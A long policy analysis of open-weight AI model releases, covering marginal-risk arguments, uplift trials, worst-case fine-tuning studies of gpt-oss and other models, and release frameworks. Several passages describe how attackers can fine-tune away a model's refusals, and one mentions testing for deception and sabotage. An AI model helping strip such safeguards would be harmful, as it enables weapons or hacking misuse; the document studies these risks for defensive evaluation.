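Zuckerberg thought that if individuals could one day use AI to invent new kinds of harm, institutions with more computing power would keep them in check as long as everyone had good models. He argued that withholding weights would not stop hostile states because they would steal the files, which fit on a thumb drive. In his view, closing American models would therefore mainly deprive universities and small companies of access.

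The argument about theft is weaker than it looks because stealing a model takes skill and time, and the attempt may fail. Even if a state succeeds, the thousands of smaller groups that could have downloaded an open model still don't have it. The argument about institutions holds only if more computing power is what defenders lack, which is plausible for spotting spam but less so for attacks that succeed before anyone notices.

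Zuckerberg openly explained how releasing Llama served Meta's interests. He did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's model, as it had depended on Apple's rules for phone apps. Releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue, because its business was not selling access to models. The release might also lead other companies to improve tools that Meta could use.

The letter did not mention that Meta could never withdraw Llama 3.1. But in April 2024 Zuckerberg had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop publishing its models if a change in their abilities made releasing them irresponsible. A developer that publishes a series of models can still withhold the next one, but that does not help if the model it has just published turns out to be dangerous.

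### DeepSeek and Moonshot AI

In July 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave the Chinese outlet 36Kr his reasons for openness, none of which concerned risk. He said that keeping a disruptive technology closed gave a company only a temporary advantage, and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He also said that DeepSeek lost little by publishing, and that its engineers found it rewarding to see others build on their work.

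When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, its technical report contained no assessment of dangerous uses. The licence let people do almost anything with the model, including distilling it. DeepSeek added a safety evaluation when *Nature* published the research in September. The company rated R1's own safety as moderate, similar to an early version of GPT-4o, and acknowledged that people could fine-tune a public model to remove its protections. By then the weights had been public for eight months, so the evaluation could only help users and inform later releases.

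Moonshot AI reported safety tests with Kimi K2, which it released in July 2025. The tests compared how well K2 and other open-weight models, including DeepSeek's, resisted attempts to get harmful answers. This was a sensible baseline, because anyone could already download the other models. But the tests measured refusals, which someone with the weights can remove. They didn't measure how much K2 could help with a dangerous task once it stopped refusing.

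A year later, Moonshot AI offered hosted access to Kimi K3 for eleven days before publishing the weights. It had probably decided to publish them before it could learn much from that hosted use, since Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) already reported on 22 July that developers would soon be able to download the model.

Both companies also had commercial reasons to publish. A foreign company that would never send confidential data to a server in China may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own computers.

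### Measuring what a release adds

Arguments about what is already available depend on marginal risk, which is the risk if the developer publishes minus the risk if it does not. Suppose fraudsters succeed 1,000 times a year before a release and 1,040 times a year after it, using the new model in 600 of the 1,040 cases. The marginal risk is 40 frauds a year. The other 560 would have happened with other tools, so counting every misuse of the model can greatly overstate the harm that its release adds.

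The harm a release adds also depends on how soon another developer would have published an equivalent model. If the gap is three months, as it was between LLaMA and Falcon, the release adds only three months' worth of extra fraud, or 10 cases. Under the "others will build it anyway" argument, the first developer permanently loses control of its model but increases harm only temporarily. This holds only if the other developer's decision is independent. If it published because the first developer had, or built on the first developer's weights, the first release is responsible for more than three months of extra fraud.

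Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a procedure. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had doubted that LLaMA would cause a wave of spam, were both among the authors. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, from a 2024 meeting on openness at Columbia University, lists the six steps. Applied to phishing, they would look roughly like this:

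1. Specify the threat, for example fraudsters who use a published model to write personal emails to office workers.
2. Estimate the risk without open models, since fraudsters already use templates, hired writers and hosted models.
3. Examine existing defences, such as spam filters and login codes sent to a phone.
4. Look for evidence that the published model gets more victims past those defences.
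5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the extra attacks.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The procedure helps explain why people disagreed about LLaMA. The senators' example of a fraudulent message concerned the first step, while Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that writing was not what held criminals back concerned the second and fourth. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies of misuse often covered different steps and made different assumptions. They concluded that research was not yet good enough to determine how much open models added to the risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons and several other harms.

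They also listed a developer's inability to withdraw access as a distinctive feature of open models. But the six steps describe conditions at a single moment. Someone applying them to LLaMA in February 2023 would have assumed that most people lacked the hardware to run it, and llama.cpp made that assumption wrong within weeks.

The US government adopted the same approach a week after Zuckerberg's letter. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that the government should not restrict the publication of powerful models because, as the advocacy group Public Knowledge summarised it, there was insufficient evidence to justify restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if the evidence changed. It also admitted that its analysis offered little insight into future models and that "quantifying the marginal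 risks and benefits is extremely difficult", a passage quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024).

NTIA's conclusion was about legal restrictions, which a government reasonably hesitates to impose without evidence. It does not imply that a developer can publish a model without evidence. A government that monitors before acting can still restrict later models, but it cannot do anything about the weights people have already downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), an essay on policy for advanced open models, also warns against treating the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety.

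By January 2025, experts broadly agreed that marginal risk was the right measure, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The next edition, a year later, was more critical of this approach.

### How small increases add up

Bengio and colleagues object that successive releases can raise the total risk substantially even if the increase from each one seems acceptable. They give no figures, but suppose the risk of some harm starts at 100 and each release raises it by 5% of its current level. One release raises it to 105, which a developer might fairly call a small change. Ten releases raise it to 100 × 1.05^10, or about 163, although each developer found that its own model added only 5%.

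| Releases | Level of risk | Increase from the latest release | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 116 | 5% | 16% |
| 4 | 122 | 5% | 22% |
| 10 | 163 | 5% | 63% |

The problem is that each model becomes part of the baseline for the next. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had the same weakness on a smaller scale. One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. If society accepted an increase of at most 20% from the starting point, the first three releases would pass and the fourth would not. Someone would then have to choose the starting point and explain to the fourth developer why it could not publish a model no worse than the third developer's.

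Small increases are also hard to detect. If 20% of people can complete a dangerous task with existing tools and 21% can with the new model, the relative increase is 5%. An experiment would need around 25,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. A much smaller trial would probably show no significant difference for any of the ten models.

The example assumes that nothing else changes. If better defences cut the risk by 5% after each release, the risk ends at about 98, slightly below where it started. Criminals may also switch from an older model to a new one without becoming able to do more. So it matters whether defences improve as fast as models do, which an assessment of one release usually does not cover.

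Developers can reply to the objection that one company's restraint changes little. If ten developers each plan one release and one of them holds back, the risk reaches 155 instead of 163. That developer gives up all the benefits of publishing and prevents about an eighth of the increase, or none of it if someone else releases a model in its place.

The reply is correct for a small developer whose model resembles several others. It is much less convincing for a company like Meta, which published one generation of Llama after another, or for any developer whose model is well ahead of the other open ones. If all ten developers accept the reply, the risk rises by the full 63%. As with the unilateralist's curse, this is a reason for them to agree on a common limit, but it doesn't help a developer decide what to do without one.

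### Which arguments can be checked

The argument that others will build a model anyway has the best-documented evidence and is the easiest to test, because the dates when replicas appeared can be checked.

| Argument | What would test it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Others will build it anyway | Time until another group publishes an equivalent | About 6 months for GPT-2, 3 for LLaMA, over 2 years for GPT-3's size |
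| Safety research needs access | Results that researchers could not get through an API | Strong for research on a model's internals |
| Defenders gain as much | Speed of attack and repair in each field | Mixed for software, thin for biology |
| Openness prevents concentrated control | Number of independent providers, prices, who can run the models | Partly a matter of values |
| The model adds little risk | Trials against existing tools | Few by 2024 |

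The differences in the first row are large. EleutherAI assumed a six-month lead for GPT-3, but a developer could have kept a model of that size from the public for four times as long.

The research argument is true, but it doesn't justify a full release, because a developer could host the research on its own systems, as the senators had suggested to Meta. The developer would then decide who gets access, which advocates of openness object to. That objection rests on the argument about concentrated control.

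That argument is partly about facts, such as whether open models lower prices, and partly about how much risk people should accept to avoid depending on a few companies. No test will settle the second part, because people who agreed on every probability could still disagree about it.

### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Zuckerberg's public position shifted on 30 July 2025, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He did not say which abilities would make him withhold a model. The statement is consistent with what he had told Patel a year earlier, but it could also mean that Meta expected to have a leading model and did not want to give it away.

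A dispute between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had begun that June. Huang said that anyone who wants AI done safely should do it in the open, and added, "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe" (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe AI, and that he had called for a national transparency standard that would cover Anthropic too.

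The dispute intensified sharply in July 2026, when Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a far lower price. The Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of theft by distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Huang told Axios that American companies should "absolutely" be free to use Chinese models. He argued that if everyone relied on a single model, it would be a single point of attack.

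Huang also wanted Anthropic to give everyone access to Claude Mythos, its restricted model with strong hacking abilities, because "open models are available anyhow". This is a marginal-risk argument, but the availability of open models shows that opening Mythos would add little risk only if they can do what Mythos does, and in that case few people would need Mythos. However, Huang was asking for Mythos "as a service", which Anthropic could have ended if it went badly.

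On 24 July Nvidia published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), with 25 signatories including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face. By early August it had 235 (Willison, 2026). The signatories conceded that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", which EleutherAI had left out in 2021. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that many researchers will find more flaws than a few. They wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

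Amodei answered three days later in *Our position on open-weights models*, published by Anthropic. He opposed a ban on open models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals or foreign armies. But he disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, whereas making and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. He wanted mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

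Both men therefore opposed a ban and disagreed mainly about when a developer or government should act. Waiting for demonstrated harm can work for a hosted model, but with published weights it can protect people only from the next model. Mandatory testing avoids this problem, but Amodei acknowledged that it would have to be global, so the Chinese government would need to take part. He thought that was possible for biological weapons.

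Both men had commercial interests at stake. Huang said that free AI "should be great for chips", which Nvidia sells. Amodei favored ending sales of powerful chips to China, which would lose Nvidia customers. Anthropic sells hosted access to its models, and a free model nearly as good threatens that business. OpenAI and Google face the same threat, but they signed the letter. Axios observed in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) that this left Anthropic alone in defending a business model all three depended on. Commercial interest therefore does not fully predict who took which side. The argument continued at the White House, where Huang pressed Amodei about his warnings, according to Stan's *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (2026).

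Zuckerberg returned to the subject in August in an essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everybody had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He expected widely available models to improve computer security in the same way, by helping people repair every system. This argument fits software better than biology, because programmers can send out a repair in hours. On biology, Zuckerberg recommended humility and pointed out that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely have.

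He also wrote that defenders would have more computing power than attackers and "in some cases" more advanced models. Defenders can have more advanced models only if someone keeps those models from the public, as Meta soon did. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in October Meta kept its strongest model, Muse Wonder, to itself for security and performance reasons. By then Meta was also offering developers its own paid API as an alternative to downloading, so publishing its best model might have cost it more than Zuckerberg's 2024 letter allowed for.

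On 15 October, Meta did publish Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that runs on two Apple desktop computers. Zuckerberg had promised that an independent board would approve Meta's safety criteria for releases and review whether models met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta said it had tested the model for the most severe risks and that the results met the thresholds in its own framework, so it no longer relied only on what was already available. It published detailed results with the weights and promised the full evaluation report later, when nobody could reverse the decision.

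## Tests run before publishing weights

When Meta tested Muse Spark Open, this kind of testing was about two years old. Until 2024, developers who published weights had mostly argued about what a model might add to existing risks without measuring it. Since then, some have tried to measure it before release, in two main ways.

One test is an uplift trial, in which researchers give some people a task and access to the model, give others the same task without the model, and compare how well they do. The other is a worst-case study, in which the developer fine-tunes its own model, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible at something dangerous, then scores the result on tests of knowledge and skill. Anyone who has the weights can train away a model's refusals, so testing only the version the developer plans to publish would not be enough.

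An uplift trial captures what can stop a person from finishing a job even when the model can give good answers, such as not knowing what to ask or failing to notice a mistake. But it can take months, and the result applies only to people like the participants. Zhang points out that the outcome depends on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they get, and that people often rely on such trials without knowing where those choices limit the result. A worst-case study can fit into the weeks before a launch and covers models that users have altered, but a high score does not show that a person could use the answers.

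### Meta's trials with Llama 3.1

Meta ran two uplift studies before it published Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and described both in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The first tested whether the model helped people hack. Meta recruited 62 employees, half of them experienced in attacking computer systems and half technical staff without that experience. According to Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), each person spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with both a search engine and the largest Llama 3.1 model. Meta recorded which of four attack stages each person completed and how long they took. Neither the experts nor the novices did significantly better with the model.

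Everyone worked without the model first, so practice could have made the model look more useful than it was, and tiredness less useful. Meta could have cancelled out these effects by giving half the volunteers the model in the first hour. With 31 people in each group, only a large improvement would have been statistically significant. But Meta also had supporting evidence from a test in which the model attacked a deliberately vulnerable computer by itself and failed to get in on all 23 attempts.

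In the second study, pairs of people had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a chemical or biological attack. Some pairs had no formal training and others had a moderate amount. The control pairs used the internet, while the rest also had Llama 3 models connected to web search, a library of scientific papers and tools for running code. Experts scored the plans for qualities such as accuracy, detail and chance of success. Meta found no significant benefit from the models and concluded that publishing them carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

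Connecting the models to search and scientific papers made the study more demanding, since models without these tools would probably have looked safer. Meta also chose a strict comparison by measuring the models against the internet rather than against rival models, which might themselves be dangerous. A model that gives no more help than the internet is unlikely to make an attack easier.

The main weakness is that Meta did not report the number of pairs or their scores. "No significant uplift" can mean that a model makes little difference or that the study was too small to detect a real effect. Meta said it had checked in advance that the sample was large enough, but readers could not verify this. The study also measured how well people planned an attack on paper, which is easier than carrying one out.

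OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* to how developers of recent open-weight models, including Llama 3, had estimated harm. Those developers reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but determined attackers would fine-tune the model first.

### Why OpenAI delayed gpt-oss

On 11 July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would delay its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, planned for the following week, to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas". Gizmodo (2025) quotes his explanation that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), his colleague Aidan Clark wrote, "This one can't be deprecated," meaning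 withdrawn from service.

OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned. Altman appealed to the option value of waiting, but he did not say what test result would have stopped the release, so outsiders can't tell how open the decision still was. OpenAI also needed to repair its reputation. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, reports that the company wanted to stop being on the "wrong side of history" while keeping its most valuable technology to itself.

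### An attacker with a seven-figure budget

The main evidence OpenAI published with gpt-oss was a worst-case study of the larger of the two models. Wallace and colleagues assumed the attacker would be a group with technical expertise, the means to collect specialised training data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This group could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but it could train the published model much further. OpenAI then played the attacker, using its own most effective training methods.

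Many developers are vaguer about the attackers they have in mind. Zhang examined the safety policies of twelve companies and found that some describe an attacker only as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", while others do not describe one at all. Testers need a fuller description to decide, for example, whether to let a model attempt a task five times or a hundred, because the right number depends on the attacker's time and money. Zhang adds that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not published such descriptions, although they have the least control over their models after release.

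Wallace and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss for biology and another for hacking to see whether either would reach the level that OpenAI's safety policy calls "High". A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI had judged its hosted model o3 to be below High, so the researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse biology questions as a baseline.

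The other comparison was with models that anyone could already download: DeepSeek's R1-0528 (an update of R1), Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. If gpt-oss was no better than these, publishing it would add little risk.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on practical knowledge that laboratory workers rarely write down, and lower on everything else. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but it was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, even after training aimed at that skill.

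OpenAI also ran four outside tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web browsing. R1-0528 was the only rival open model in this part of the study because Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's analysis.

Training for hacking achieved much less. The model's score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, every model failed every time unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. A well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws might manage that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.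 Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too early, which training on hacking puzzles did little to fix.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance what the best models could do. OpenAI writes in the model card that its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the fine-tuning tests, and that the model did not reach High capability even after fine-tuning. OpenAI published gpt-oss knowing that it might make biological misuse slightly easier. Wallace and colleagues do not estimate how much harm this could cause or compare it with the benefits of the release, so the test scores alone could not show whether the added capability was acceptable.

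### Which way the comparison leans

OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open models as it did gpt-oss or give them the same tools, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fine-tuning raises gpt-oss from 60 to 70 on a test, while a rival scores 65 as downloaded. OpenAI would report that gpt-oss adds 5 points, but it would add nothing if the same training raised the rival to 73.

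The bias therefore strengthens OpenAI's claim that the marginal risk was small. But it also means the study understates what attackers could already do. In the example, an attacker who fine-tuned the rival could reach 73, higher than any score OpenAI would have measured.

Other flaws in the testing could make gpt-oss look safer than it was. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their supporting software fairly simple, so a better attacker might have made the model more capable. They also compared only test scores. The larger gpt-oss has less than a fifth as many parameters as R1, so more people can afford to run it, which can add risk even if it only matches R1 on a test. The researchers listed ease of use among the factors they had not measured.

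### What the outside reviewers could check

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods before the release and published its account in October (METR, 2025). It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. In an appendix to the model card, OpenAI listed the recommendations it had implemented and those it had not. OpenAI had asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and it did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

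The review led OpenAI to fix one test, ProtocolQA, which had overestimated how well models could find mistakes in laboratory instructions, and to run all the models again. It also led OpenAI to add training data aimed at this skill, so that the fine-tuned model had a fairer chance of doing well.

ProtocolQA was unusually important. METR points out that it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 wasn't already above OpenAI's expert baselines. A model could therefore match or beat experts on most of the tests and still be below OpenAI's High level. METR asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for that level, including which expert scores a model would have to exceed.

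OpenAI first replied that it made a "holistic" judgement from test results, possible attacks, safeguards and other evidence. It later told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Setting a threshold in advance keeps a developer from moving it after seeing the results, but outsiders can't confirm that the developer kept to it unless they know what it was.

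METR's confidentiality agreement also gave OpenAI the right to approve its account of the review. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an unpublished draft, though METR said this did not change its conclusions. The review is good evidence that OpenAI's methods improved, but it could not show that the company had chosen the right threshold for release.

### Inkling and the most open option

Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, published the weights of its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. The model has 975 billion parameters and handles text, images and sound. The company previewed a smaller version, Inkling-Small, at the same time but withheld the weights until it had finished testing the model, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

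Thinking Machines' own staff tested the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking, their responses to harmful requests, and whether they could use dangerous knowledge in realistic settings. Four outside organisations got early access to Inkling. FAR.AI tested it for help with weapons and hacking, Apollo Research for deception and sabotage, Scale AI for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users. Thinking Machines also ran a fine-tuning study to find the models' worst-case abilities.

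Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (31 July 2026) concludes that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that from existing open models. The company also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of adapting it, could make harmful abilities easier to use. This partly filled the gap in OpenAI's comparison of scores.

Other published results make the conclusion plausible for hacking. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling scored 63.8% on a test of command-line tasks, compared with 82.7% for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI. Someone who wanted a free model to help with an attack already had a stronger choice. General ability is a less reliable guide to a model's skill in biology, where training data can matter a great deal.

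The evidence on biology is harder to judge from the model card. Thinking Machines reports testing versions with their refusals suppressed, which was the right approach, but the card gives no scores for them, so readers have to trust the company's conclusions. The card does give scores for how well the released version resists harmful requests, but these matter less because users can remove the refusals.

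Thinking Machines drew a general rule from this work: "at each step, choose the most open option the evidence supports." A developer might first offer monitored access on its own servers, then let users fine-tune the model there, and publish the weights only when it has enough evidence. A model that is too risky to publish today could become safe later, as companies repair their software and build better defences.

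The rule does not specify how much evidence is enough. If tests find no added risk, one developer could say that the evidence supports publication, while a more cautious one could say that the tests were too weak to support it. Thinking Machines skipped the intermediate stages when it released Inkling. It published the weights on the day it launched hosted access, so it could not learn from public use first. It justified this on the grounds that Inkling was not among the most capable models, so the decision depends heavily on how Inkling compares with rival models.

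Axios reports that the company used data generated by rival open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training Inkling. An earlier release can therefore improve a later model as well as make it look less risky by comparison.

### Zones for release and suspension

Z.AI and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, have proposed a more formal procedure. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) sort models into three zones. They consider it necessary to fine-tune a model to find its worst-case abilities before open release.

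| Zone | Judgement | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even after users alter the model | Publishes the weights, with documentation and a way to report problems |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further safeguards | Releases in stages, limits access to approved users, or hosts the model while deciding |
| Red | The model crosses a line for unacceptable harm | Suspends or postpones release and reassesses |

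The same ability can put an open model in a higher zone than a hosted one. Tse and colleagues want developers to consider four things: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a skilled group could get out of it, and how well society could withstand the harm. Publishing the weights makes the first three worse because the developer can no longer choose or monitor users, but it can help society withstand harm by giving defenders their own model. They therefore recommend danger thresholds that are lower for open models but could rise as defences improve.

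Tse and colleagues cite Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and opened an API, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This gave the company several chances to stop. It is a useful example from a developer that competes by publishing its models, although Z.AI helped write the framework and had an interest in presenting its release favourably.

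For the yellow zone, Tse and colleagues list controlled downloads for approved users as one way to avoid the full risk of open release. That looks optimistic after the LLaMA leak, and hosted access fits the zone's purpose much better.

Tse and colleagues also advise lighter tests for open models well below the best hosted ones. This saves effort while the hosted models are fairly harmless, but they keep improving. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 100 and the best hosted model scores 80. An open model at 60 is well below both. Two years later, the best hosted model scores 200 and an open model scores 120, which is 40% below the hosted one but above the danger level. Developers would need to check the fixed red lines as well as the gap, and their framework combines the two through an overall judgement instead of a single formula.

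A model's zone also depends on how long its safeguards last. Tse and colleagues consider careful filtering of the training data one of the strongest protections, because users cannot easily restore knowledge that a model never learned. OpenAI, however, roughly halved several sets of biology data for gpt-oss, and the model still did about as well in biology as OpenAI's hosted o4-mini, which had no such reduction. This result is compatible with Tse and colleagues' view, since halving the data may leave most of the useful knowledge in place. Even a thoroughly filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone gave it later.

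Tse and colleagues acknowledge that a developer cannot reverse a model's release if new evidence later moves the model into the red zone. The developer can only help other people respond, for example by warning them or working with platforms that host copies.

### What benchmark scores say about laboratory work

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both used tests in place of dangerous tasks that they could not ethically or practically carry out. In biology, a model's high score on written questions is worrying only if the model can also help someone succeed in a laboratory. The best public evidence on whether models can do this is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

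Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. They used a harmless virus and worked without instruction on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

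| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. The models clearly did not produce a large increase in the number of people who completed the core tasks, but they may have helped with parts of the work. Participants with models got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In a later analysis that combined the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have lowered the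 chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a very different result for computer-based biology tasks. Novices who had several leading models were about four times as accurate as novices who had ordinary internet search, according to Zhang. Both studies used models from the same period, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so better models do not explain the difference. Getting the right answer on a screen does not seem to be what limited most people in the laboratory.

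Hong's records suggest that this was partly because the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences or materials. Hong and colleagues think that novices may not know enough to recognise wrong answers. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a hand movement is easier to copy from a video than from a description. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

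The trial was much less sensitive than its designers had hoped because hardly anyone finished the core tasks. The designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to do so. If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the share who finished from about 7% to 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Someone who initially gave such an effect a 15% probability, and otherwise expected no effect, should lower that probability only to about 11% after seeing the trial's result. The result is much stronger evidence against a tripling of the odds, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting.

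The trial gives OpenAI's decision some support in hindsight. Participants could use o3, which had beaten the fine-tuned gpt-oss on most of OpenAI's biology tests, but it did not turn many novices into competent laboratory workers. The researchers had also turned off the automated filters that normally block some requests. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials and equip a laboratory, which the participants did not have to do.

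But the trial measured laboratory work without including skilled attackers, so it is weak evidence about the attacker OpenAI had assumed. A group with a million dollars for computing could probably hire a biologist, who would be more likely to notice a model's mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case, and the models they tested are now more than a year old. OpenAI's study did cover a skilled attacker, but it measured answers to questions rather than laboratory work. None of these studies gave a maliciously fine-tuned model to experienced people in a laboratory, a test that would come closest to the case developers fear most.

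### Results that go out of date

Even a good test measures only what a model can do with the methods available when it is run. After the weights are published, people can train the model further, connect it to better tools or write software that helps it plan longer tasks. Suppose a model scores 80 at publication, the danger threshold is 100, and better methods raise the score by 10% a year. The model would score about 97 after two years and 106 after three. The original test would have been accurate, but the developer could no longer act on the result of a new one.

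A developer can leave a wider margin below the threshold, as Tse and colleagues recommend, but choosing the margin is difficult because nobody knows how much later methods will add to a model's capabilities. METR notes that OpenAI's study also left out groups with more money than its assumed attacker, including groups that intend no harm. For example, a biology company could retrain gpt-oss at great expense for its own research and publish the retrained model, which other people could then misuse without paying for the training.

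To address part of this problem, OpenAI used training methods that few attackers could match and looked for easy improvements itself. On the hacking tests, none of the other methods it tried added more than four points. Having the model answer biology questions many times and choosing the most common answer did not help either. These results make a quick, easy improvement less likely, but they cannot rule out methods that had not been invented by August 2025.

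Another possible reply is that newer models will replace an old one before it becomes dangerous. An attacker in 2028 is unlikely to spend a million dollars improving a model from 2025 if a better one is free. This limits how much additional harm the old model can do, but only because a more capable replacement is also public. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could reach a high level of risk without any single large step. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach OpenAI's High level if progress continued, and called for safeguards that survive fine-tuning and for better defences in society.

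Thinking Machines describes safety testing as "an imperfect but essential proxy" and relies partly on those wider defences. It plans to give defenders access to capable models and use what it learns from each release to decide on the next. That could protect people from later models and from some misuse of earlier ones, if defenders can act on the warning in time. In August 2026, Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* invited research on how quickly safeguards weaken as an attacker uses more time, data or effort. Reliable estimates would give developers a basis for choosing a safety margin, which they currently have to guess.

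## Holding models back on measured capability in 2026

OpenAI published gpt-oss because its tests placed the model below a danger threshold it had defined in advance. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each built a model whose hacking ability alarmed its developer, and each had to decide how to respond. Both companies host their models, so they could still choose who used them and which requests to block.

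### From a test result to a decision

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a developer describes in advance, along with what the developer will do if a model reaches it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model at High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a model at Critical, it must sufficiently minimize them during development, whether or not it plans a release. The company's Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to require.

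In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can do either of these things:

- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a broad goal

A developer can therefore still release a model that has crossed a threshold, but it must show that its safeguards are good enough, which it judges itself. It could approve a model as a hosted service but reject the same model as a download.

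A developer also has to decide how much proof it needs before it acts. Suppose the threshold is 100 and a model scores 90 on tests, give or take 15. A company that waits for proof would change nothing, while one that acts unless it can rule out the danger would add safeguards immediately, as OpenAI did with its model Astra in August.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

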